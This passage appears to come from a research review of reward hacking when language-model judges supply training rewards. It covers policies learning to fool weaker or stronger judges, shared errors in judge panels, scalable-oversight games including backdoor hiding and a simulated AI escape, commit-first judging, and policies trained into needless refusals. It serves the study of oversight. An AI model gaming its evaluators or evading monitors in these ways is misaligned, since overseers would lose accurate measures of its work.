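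Two attempts to make the judge's task easier backfired. In one, the judge chose between two solutions, and the policy learned to exploit it even faster because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the policy had to write its solution as short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

The decline came sooner when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly work a problem out. In a variant of this experiment, they instructed the policy to give wrong answers. The policy started from a lower accuracy, learned to disregard the instruction, and only then began to exploit the judge, more slowly than without the instruction. Kenton and colleagues think that disregarding the instruction took about a fifth of the training.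 By then the reward was already high, so the policy could gain less by fooling the judge. The pace of the decline therefore depends on more than which two models are used.

### The argument from the gap

Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their results with a weakened judge seem to support this, but weakening a judge both makes it worse in absolute terms and puts it further behind the policy. Either change could explain the result. If the gap is the cause, a developer can stay safe by always using a judge more capable than the policy, but if the judge's own errors are the cause, even that judge may fail.

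Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the gap view its most exact form. They model oversight as a contest between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehavior, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model gets a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale familiar from chess. A Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

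1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins one contest in eleven.

The researchers then related these ratings to general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. They modelled skill at a role as flat until a chatbot is capable enough to play, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once further ability brings no benefit. They fitted this curve to four games: Mafia, a party game of hidden identities; a debate in front of a judge; a contest to hide and find backdoors in code; and a simulated escape from an AI company.

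From the fitted lines, they estimated that when the target model is 400 points stronger in general ability than the initial overseer, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape. These figures assume a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, wherever that improves the odds. Even the debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. The estimates are lower still for larger gaps.

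But the same fitted lines don't support a simple gap view. On the rising part of each line, a Guard with general ability g_G has the rating c_G + m_G × g_G, where c_G and m_G are constants for that game, and the Houdini's rating has the same form. The contest therefore turns on

E_G − E_H = (c_G − c_H) + m_G × g_G − m_H × g_H

If the two slopes are equal, only the gap between g_G and g_H matters. If m_H is zero, the result depends on the Guard's ability and not the Houdini's. Engels and colleagues found roughly this in debate and in the simulated escape, where more capable Houdinis did no better than less capable ones. With backdoors, the Houdini's rating rose steeply with ability and the Guard's barely rose. More capable Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder for the Guard to spot.

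The games also lack what makes RLAIF risky, because the researchers prompted the models to play and didn't train them against each other. A policy in reinforcement learning makes thousands of scored attempts against the same judge, and it may discover weaknesses that a much more capable model would never find in a single game.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations with actual training. Wang paired each policy with several judges, so that some pairings had similar gaps but different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems after brief fine-tuning. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Wang ran each of the twelve pairings two to four times.

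Each judge read a problem and a solution and answered yes or no on whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first. The reward was a rescaled measure of how strongly the judge favored "yes". Training used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, for 150 to 250 steps.

Before training began, Wang set a bar for acceptance in each pairing so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers. The main measure, the fooled fraction, tracks what happens to wrong answers at that same bar:

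h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. The fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. With the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, for example, the FPR rose from 0.27 to 0.86, which makes the fooled fraction about 0.8. Onset is the first step at which h reaches 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

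The judges accepted more and more of the held-out answers, but average accuracy never rose more than four points above its starting value in any pairing, and in several it collapsed. When the 1B OLMo judge trained the 0.5B policy, it ended up accepting essentially all of the policy's answers, though only 2% were right. In the run by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, the policy learned something from the judge before its accuracy declined.

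To check that the policies could learn at all, Wang repeated the training with gold labels as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges can't be attributed to them. On the original 200 problems, the 1.5B policy's best average gain was 5.5 points with gold labels and 3.7 with a judge, a difference well within the noise. The harm from poor judges is much clearer. By step 150, the 1.5B policy scored 65% with gold labels and 43% with the 1.5B Qwen judge.

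A developer watching the training answers would have missed this, because their accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve pairings, sometimes by more than 20 points. Those answers were sampled randomly, whereas the held-out test took the policy's most probable word at every step. When Wang measured both on the same problems, 50 steps of training with the 3B judge had raised the 1.5B policy's sampled accuracy by 23 points and its most-probable-word accuracy by 3.5 points, the latter again within the noise. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent in giving the answers it already favored, as in the idealized theory of self-rewarding. The same thing happened early in training with gold labels, so it isn't a sign that the judge was fooled.

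### Same gap, different judge

Wang measured the judge's lead over the policy as logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). Before training any policy with the 3B Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons that should distinguish between the explanations.

| Comparison | Policy | Qwen judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
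| 1 | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

The size of the gap between judge and policy did not decide the outcome. In both comparisons, the judge with the bigger lead over its policy failed sooner and more deeply. For example, the 3B judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet it failed 3.5 times sooner and about twice as deeply. The judge with the higher AUC did better in both comparisons.

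Across all twelve pairings, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so judges that better separated right from wrong at the start tended to end up less fooled. The plateau's correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. For onset, the intervals for both correlations include zero. Twelve pairings are too few to show that AUC predicts better than the lead. The pairings also share judges and policies, so the true intervals should be wider than these.

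AUC also depends on the policy, because Wang computed it on the answers of the policy in each pairing. Four judges trained both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers, so the better policy's mistakes were harder for them to detect. A correlation with AUC may therefore partly reflect the policy's ability.

A more direct check is to hold the judge fixed and compare the two policies. If the gap mattered much in this range, the 1.5B policy should have fooled each judge more than the smaller policy did. With the 1.5B Qwen judge and the 3B Llama judge, the two policies' plateaus were within 0.04 of each other. The 3B Qwen judge was fooled less by the larger policy (0.65) than by the smaller one (0.82). The larger policy fooled the 7B judge slightly more, but this difference vanished once Wang corrected for right answers that the grading program had misread.

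### Judges that no policy had outgrown

Most of these judges were larger than the policies they trained. The table shows the results for seven of them with the 0.5B policy, which started at 33% accuracy.

| Judge | AUC at start | FPR at start | FPR, steps 101–150 | Plateau | Policy accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 25% |
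| Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 21% |

A policy can fool a judge that is better than it at solving the problems. The 1.5B Qwen judge could solve 60.5% of the held-out problems, nearly twice as many as the 0.5B policy, but it still ended up accepting 99% of that policy's wrong answers. The 7B judge, about 15 times the policy's size, came to accept almost half of them.

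All these judges accepted some wrong answers from the first training step, and GRPO made answers like those more common, so the policy didn't need to outwit the judges. Wang and a Claude agent read 220 of the wrong answers that judges accepted and found fluent, ordinary mistakes. In 127 of them the plan was wrong, in 54 the first error was a slip of arithmetic, and in 28 the policy had misread the problem. In one answer that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. These mistakes don't resemble the theatrical tactics that Kenton and colleagues saw. Their judge reasoned at length, which may have made it less likely to miss a plain arithmetic slip, but this is a guess.

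Larger judges did better within each family, though for the OLMo judges the difference was only just beyond what chance could produce. Across families, size predicted performance poorly. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, and the 7B OLMo judge did no better than the 3B Qwen judge. AUC put those three in the right order, but it also had exceptions. With the 1.5B policy, Qwen3-0.6B and the 3B Llama judge started with almost the same AUC, about 0.70, but Qwen3-0.6B failed sooner and more severely.

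### When the judge is the weaker model

Qwen3-0.6B was the only judge in Wang's study smaller than its policy. It lasted about as long as the 1.5B Qwen judge did against the same policy, and slightly longer by the 0.5 threshold (step 30 versus step 21). Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. This result doesn't support a gap effect, but it is only weak evidence against one. Qwen3-0.6B was barely behind the policy in ability, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems to the policy's 61%. It also belonged to a newer model family and used a different prompt format. The larger judge's plateau was already 0.97, so a smaller judge had almost no room to do worse.

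Neither experiment settles whether a judge falling behind the policy does extra damage. Kenton and colleagues' judge did fall behind, but they compared it only with a weakened version of itself, in a handful of runs. Wang varied the policy and the judge separately, but the models were small, the judges couldn't reason before answering, and the policy was rarely stronger than the judge.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also varied the gap between policy and judge, by keeping one judge and changing the policy's size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three frontier models served as the reference. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and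 measured the share that all three panel members rejected. That share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policies, so policy size had no visible effect.

Changing the judge to GPT-OSS-120B did make a difference. With the 7B policy, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. This favors the view that the judge's own errors matter most. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test how well GPT-4o-mini could answer the medical questions itself, so it isn't clear that even the 32B policy had overtaken it.

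*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that training a 1.7B model as a judge for a 1.7B policy brought no improvement over prompting an untrained judge, whereas training a 32B judge did help the same policy. The paper attributes this difference to the capability gap between judge and policy. But a 32B model is also a better judge regardless of the policy's size, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

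The best evidence for the gap comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by repeated DPO on fresh pairs of stories. A 4B judge chose the better story in each pair, and a 32B model fine-tuned on Reddit users' votes stood in for the gold label. When the judge reasoned before choosing, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the 8B policy, the only one larger than the judge, peaked around step 130.

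The difference in size between policy and judge can't fully explain this result, though the result is consistent with the policy outgrowing its judge. The same problem did not occur when the 8B policy was paired with a 4B judge that gave its verdict straight away, even though the difference in size was the same. That policy peaked at step 450 and reached the highest average rating of any pairing in the study.

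These results also suggest that a judge's measured quality does not decide how well the policy turns out. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often than the other judges did, but they usually trained worse policies. An earlier checkpoint of one 4B reasoning judge, with 79.2% agreement, worked better for training policies than a later one with 82.3%. Testing a judge on fixed outputs evidently doesn't fully measure how it handles the stories a policy learns to write.

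The reference model may be part of the problem, though, because it may have shared the preferences of the judges that did well. Like them, it gave verdicts without reasoning and came from the Qwen3 family. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen model compare the best stories from two pairs of runs, stories from the runs trained with the quick judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one highly rated set, 94% of the stories opened with the same line.

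In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues go further than either explanation. They hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. On this view, a better judge only delays the exploitation. Consistent with this, every judge in Wang's study became easier to fool. But only one of the four runs that paired the 7B judge with the 0.5B policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5, and the errors that GPT-OSS-120B let through showed no sign of growing. With longer training, the policies might have learned to exploit both judges more, but neither study ran long enough to tell.

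## Errors that judges share and pass on

When a policy has learned to exploit one judge, adding others to catch what the first one misses only works if the judges make different mistakes. Judges from different companies make many of the same ones.

### Why plausible answers pass

Most of the judges described so far are reference-free, meaning they see the question and the policy's answer but have no correct answer to compare it with. Such a judge could solve the problem itself before giving a verdict, but a request for a verdict doesn't force it to. It can instead check that each step of the given solution looks normal, which is much less work. This check is fairly reliable as long as most wrong answers look wrong. Training makes it less reliable by making wrong answers that look right more common.

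*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how much a judge's accuracy suffers when it lacks the correct answer. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge scored 0.645 when it had only the answer it was judging, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with the correct answer. These scores correspond to discrimination of 0.29, 0.70 and 0.84. Part of the last improvement arises because a right answer repeats the reference, so the judge can match the two.

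Recent models have the same weakness. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), GPT-6 Luna and two open models rated explanations of denied requests. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated the explanations that told the requester what to change from those that didn't (AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62). GPT-6 Luna's answers to another question in the same prompt, whether changing the named facts would get the request allowed, had an AUC of 0.97. That question has an advantage because it describes the label itself, but the contrast suggests that a judge may check very little when asked only whether something is correct.

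In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on its own judgments. The model wrote four answers to each GSM8K question and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. On 1,319 held-out questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were right stayed near 0.20. The wrong answers accepted after training were neatly laid out, contained arithmetic mistakes, and were shorter on average than those accepted before.

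A control run kept everything the same but rewarded an exact match with the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts and not from DPO, but it isn't inevitable. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

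The accuracy of 0.20 was low by design. Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning and made it answer in a terse format so that it would give many wrong answers to exploit. Policies that could reason first started with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.88, and after training the judge overstated their accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a factual test on which the policy started at 0.89, the judge slightly understated accuracy.

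### How far a judge can overstate accuracy

The effect of reasoning follows from some simple bookkeeping. If the policy's accuracy is a, the judge accepts a share a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR of all answers. Subtracting a gives the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy, which Zhou calls the judge–truth gap:

judge–truth gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR)

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. This differs from the generation-verification gap.

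Before training, the policy's accuracy was 0.209, and the judge had a TPR of 0.964 and an FPR of 0.651. The gap was therefore

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

The judge overstated accuracy by 51 percentage points before training. After training, the gap averaged 73.5 points over three runs, so training added a little under a third of the final gap.

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because a judge can't accept more than all of the answers. No experiment could break this bound as long as both sides use the same accuracy, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. In training without reasoning, the gap came close to the bound, reaching 0.735 out of a possible 0.791. In a run with reasoning, it reached 0.086 out of a possible 0.164. The gap in that run was small because wrong answers were rare, though the judge still accepted 54% of them.

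Zhou also uses the policy's starting accuracy to predict the largest gap that training can produce. This prediction is testable, and it fails if accuracy falls. In Wang's worst collapse, under the 1B OLMo judge, the policy started at 33% accuracy, so the predicted maximum gap was 0.67, but the gap ended at 0.98.

### Why a panel may not help

Judges that had played no part in training also missed the mistakes that Qwen3-4B missed. The table shows the share of the policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs. The panel accepts an answer only if all three members do. The last row is the product of the three members' rates, which is the share the panel would accept if their errors were independent.

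| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Same panel, if errors were independent | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and an average of 65% over all three runs. The last row shows that it failed for two reasons. Before training, shared errors nearly doubled the number of wrong answers the panel accepted. After training, each member accepted so many wrong answers that even a panel whose members erred independently would have accepted almost half of them. This rise in individual error rates also comes from something the judges share, because training against one judge raised the error rates of the others.

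Zhou argues that this problem remains under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection, such as a majority or unanimous vote. The argument assumes that every wrong answer has some level of plausibility, that no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises, and that the votes are otherwise independent. If training makes a wrong answer more plausible, each judge's chance of accepting it rises or stays the same, and so does the panel's. If every judge is almost certain to accept the answer, the panel is too.

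Suppose half of all wrong answers look poor and each judge accepts 20% of those, while the other half look good and each judge accepts 80%. Each judge then has a false positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, three such judges would unanimously accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but they accept 26% because they tend to be fooled by the same ones. A majority vote accepts 50%, no better than a single judge. If training then makes every wrong answer look good, a unanimous panel accepts 51%, a single judge 80% and a majority vote 90%, so the majority vote is now worse than a single judge.

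The argument depends almost entirely on the judges responding to one shared kind of plausibility. It doesn't apply to a panel in which one judge overlooks arithmetic errors and another is swayed by a confident tone, because a change that fools the first might not fool the second. Zhou's measurements are consistent with the assumption of shared plausibility but don't prove it. The three judges' acceptances of wrong answers had pairwise correlations between 0.29 and 0.38. When the panel's unanimous verdict became the training reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%, so the policy had evidently found something that fooled judges in general.

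Judges share errors even when nobody has trained a policy to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one implies the other. A standard formula converts the average correlation r between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

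Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and the roughly 94% that independent judges would have reached. The gold labels were the majority view of 100 people on items that often divided them, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

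Better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models shared few errors with the leading ones, and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Yet the panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), because the extra judges were much weaker. On a second set of comparisons, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

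Even a different type of grader may make many of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a separate kind of grading system.

### Making the judge answer first

If judges go wrong because they follow the answer they are shown, a developer can try to make them solve the problem independently. Zhou first told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the policy's if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer remained in the prompt. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this method commit-first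 judging.

Under this rule, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself. If its own answer doesn't depend on the policy's, its FPR can't exceed its error rate on the problems the policy gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which puts the ceiling at about 0.07. An FPR of 0.719 is far above that, so the judge told to recompute can't have been doing so independently.

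Zhou credits the whole improvement to the order of the steps, but having more tokens to reason with may also have helped. In the experiment with the Gemma policy, judges could write up to 2,048 tokens when they solved the problem first, compared with 256 when they scored an answer they could see.

Hiding the policy's answer from the judge until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. When used as a training reward, this stricter version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. It prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

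These tests don't show what happens when a policy becomes more competent than its judge, because the policy was right 20% of the time and the judge 93% of the time. The matching rule gives some idea of what would happen. Suppose a judge can solve 93 of 100 problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other seven. On those seven, it rejects every right answer and rewards its own mistake. A policy that maximizes the reward learns to copy the judge on all 100 problems, so the judge accepts all its answers, but only 93% are right. The judge shares the policy's remaining errors and accepts them all, so the FPR is 1. The judge–truth gap is only 0.07, because it can't exceed the share of problems that the judge gets wrong.

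If the judge's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the policy's accuracy on the training problems can rise as far as the share of problems on which the judge's most frequent answer is right. A judge that reaches the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer more than 15% of the time, still rewards the right answer most. If it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, it trains the policy to give that answer instead.

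The policy may do better than that on new problems if it learns a method from cases the judge gets right and applies it to others. Matching a judge's answers is much like learning from a weak model's labels, and in experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong students often did better than their weak supervisors. However, a matching rule would still reject right answers when the judge is wrong. Kenton and colleagues' policy peaked at 72.6% on problems of which its judge solved 66.7%, so this would happen on at least 5.9% of them. Commit-first judging removes most wrongful acceptances, but it also rejects right answers that the judge can't reach, and these become more common as the policy improves.

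Gozel found both the benefit and the drawback in a small experiment on code. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 candidate solutions in rounds of eight, and each later round started from the two best solutions of the round before. Half of the score used to select candidates came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests, which were not used for selection, measured whether the code was correct. The table gives the number of candidates that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, in two runs of each kind.

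| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the code wrongly merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. Commit-first judging worked because the judge's own solution was correct, which took some luck. When Gozel asked the judge to solve the task three more times, it succeeded only once. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three attempts, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 candidates.

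On the second task, the judge's solution accepted malformed text and passed two thirds of the hidden tests. One commit-first run ended with candidates that passed the same fraction, although their scores averaged 0.99. The other commit-first run recovered to 96%. Two other tasks were too easy to show any effect, and the experiment used selection without training, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Gozel discloses founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

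Zhou found the same dependence on the judge's ability in a larger test, which involved choosing among 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. Making an 8B judge commit to its own solution first cut the judge–truth gap from 0.38 to 0.23. Doing the same with a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, widened the gap from 0.59 to 0.64.

The method also needs answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most open-ended research. It is rare even where it would fit. Gozel checked 24 suitable judge configurations included with popular evaluation software, and none used it. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the candidate's answer already in view, similar to the one that left Zhou's false positive rate at 0.719.

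### What a policy learns from wrongful rejections

Judges can reject right answers even when they don't have to solve the problem. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had judges compare answers with an answer key in which some entries had been replaced with false ones. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this comparison fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the key contained a random false answer. Judges often rejected answers that clearly matched the key because the key contradicted their own answers. The newer GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points.

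A policy that is wrongly denied a reward on one question can still earn rewards on others. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to find out which verdicts affect a policy's behavior on new questions. Their policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered trivia from memory or said "I don't know". Answers the grader accepted earned 1, answers it rejected earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

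One of the judges, Qwen3.5-9B, gave each answer a probability of being correct. With the threshold at 0.5, it accepted so many wrong answers that policies learned to answer almost everything. The researchers therefore raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, roughly 0.98, the judge accepted about 35% of the untrained policy's answers. It rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

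Among Llama's 750 training questions, 17 were about the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98% of questions about other former-state capitals, which had not appeared in training and which it had previously answered correctly. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased this knowledge.

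The update rule helps explain why so few verdicts had such an effect. Suppose seven of eight sampled answers are "Rome" and get 0, and one is "I don't know" and gets 0.5. Under GRPO, the refusal receives an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven receive −0.38 each. The policy evidently learns to refuse similar questions as well, though it could have learned to refuse only that one.

To show that these verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of its verdicts on the training questions and changed only the twelve about former states. They used a lenient setting, at which the judge accepts as many answers as an answer key would. Llama refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when all twelve were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Across three runs of each kind, the highest refusal rate with the twelve accepted was 13%, and the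 lowest with them rejected was 79%. In a similar test with a stricter judge, rejecting only four of the twelve made Llama refuse 85%.

The policies also exaggerated the judges' doubts. When a judge was only more doubtful about one kind of question, the policy trained on it refused nearly all questions of that kind. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, depending on the judge, but still answered most of the present-day ones that the judge would have rejected.

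A panel didn't prevent this. Yue and Vance used the majority vote of five judges, with thresholds set so that the panel also accepted 35% of answers. The panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. The Qwen policy then refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 95%. A more lenient panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers didn't train a policy with it, so they showed the failure only for a panel as strict as this one.

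A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, avoided the problem, and its policies never refused to name a capital they had known. But little of its knowledge carried over to new questions. Per hundred new questions, its policies corrected 2.0 wrong answers and spoiled 1.5 right ones. The researchers also trained policies with a grader that had no outside knowledge. It accepted whatever answer at least 20 of the untrained policy's 32 samples agreed on, and when there was no such answer, it rewarded only "I don't know". Those policies corrected 0.8 answers and spoiled 1.1. The stronger judge's knowledge added (2.0 − 1.5) − (0.8 − 1.1) = 0.8, or about one extra correct answer per hundred questions. Using the answer key as the grader added 0.4.

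This makes sense for trivia, because a reward can only strengthen answers that the policy already produces, and learning one country's capital doesn't reveal another's. But in mathematics, a method that solves one problem can solve others, as Kenton and colleagues' answer-key run showed. Yue and Vance also used a KL penalty, and far more answers to new questions changed without it.

Similarly, when a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy usually memorized it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The persuasive habits of Kenton and colleagues' policy spread in the same way. An error is likely to spread if it depends on something the policy can recognize elsewhere, such as a topic or writing style.

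If the judge's knowledge adds so little, a policy might as well use its own votes to learn when to answer. The grader that used the 20-vote rule did about as well as the answer key, averaged over both policies and three sets of questions. The policies trained with it refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about capitals of former states whose answers they had known. The grader did worse on one set of questions where the Qwen policy was overconfident, and correcting for that took some labeled examples.

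The loss of a whole category of answers is easy to miss in the total number of refusals. Policies trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they had known per hundred new questions. Policies that said "I don't know" equally often, but were trained with a grader that rejected right answers at random, withheld 26.6. Training with the strict judges had concentrated the refusals on the topics those judges doubted.

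## How to tell that training has passed the judge's competence

Developers use an AI judge when trusted labels are scarce, so they also have few labels for detecting when the judge has begun to fail. Even a small trusted sample gives some warning. Without one, developers have to rely on indirect signs in the training run, or on tests of the judge and the policy before training begins.

### What a small trusted sample can show

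With a few hundred gold labels, a developer can compare the share of outputs that the judge accepts with the share that are right. If acceptance rises while accuracy stays flat, the judge is failing. A close match between the two is little proof that the judge is reliable, because wrongful rejections can cancel out wrongful acceptances in the judge–truth gap that Zhou measured. For example, if 80% of outputs are right, and the judge rejects 10% of those but accepts 40% of the wrong ones, it accepts exactly 80% of all outputs. It is therefore worth separately tracking the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts.

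Small samples also measure accuracy imprecisely. The standard error, roughly how far a sample's accuracy tends to fall from the true figure, is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

for accuracy a and n labeled outputs. With 200 outputs and 80% accuracy, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. A comparison of two checkpoints contains the errors of both samples, so its standard error is 4.0 points, and a decline has to reach about 8 points before it stands out from chance at the usual 95% level. The whole gain of Kenton and colleagues' policy, about six points, would be too small to see. To detect a fall from 80% to 77% four times out of five, a developer would need about 2,900 labels at each checkpoint.

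Checking more often doesn't solve the problem. If 20 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 80%, and a developer labeled 200 fresh outputs from each, the highest score would average about 85%. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint helps somewhat. If one output in ten changes between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.2 points. In mathematics, the same answer key can then be used for every checkpoint, but with essays, someone has to label each checkpoint's outputs separately. Wang had an answer key and tested on 200 problems, but the standard error was still 3.3 to 3.5 points, about as large as the best average gain in any pairing.

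The FPR is a more sensitive measure because it moves much further. Those 200 outputs include only 40 wrong answers, so the standard error of a change in FPR is around 10 points, but the FPR rose by more than 30 points in all twelve of Wang's pairings. A rising FPR doesn't mean that accuracy has peaked. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before accuracy on the training answers peaked. The FPR also becomes less reliable as the policy improves, since 200 outputs at 95% accuracy contain only ten wrong answers.

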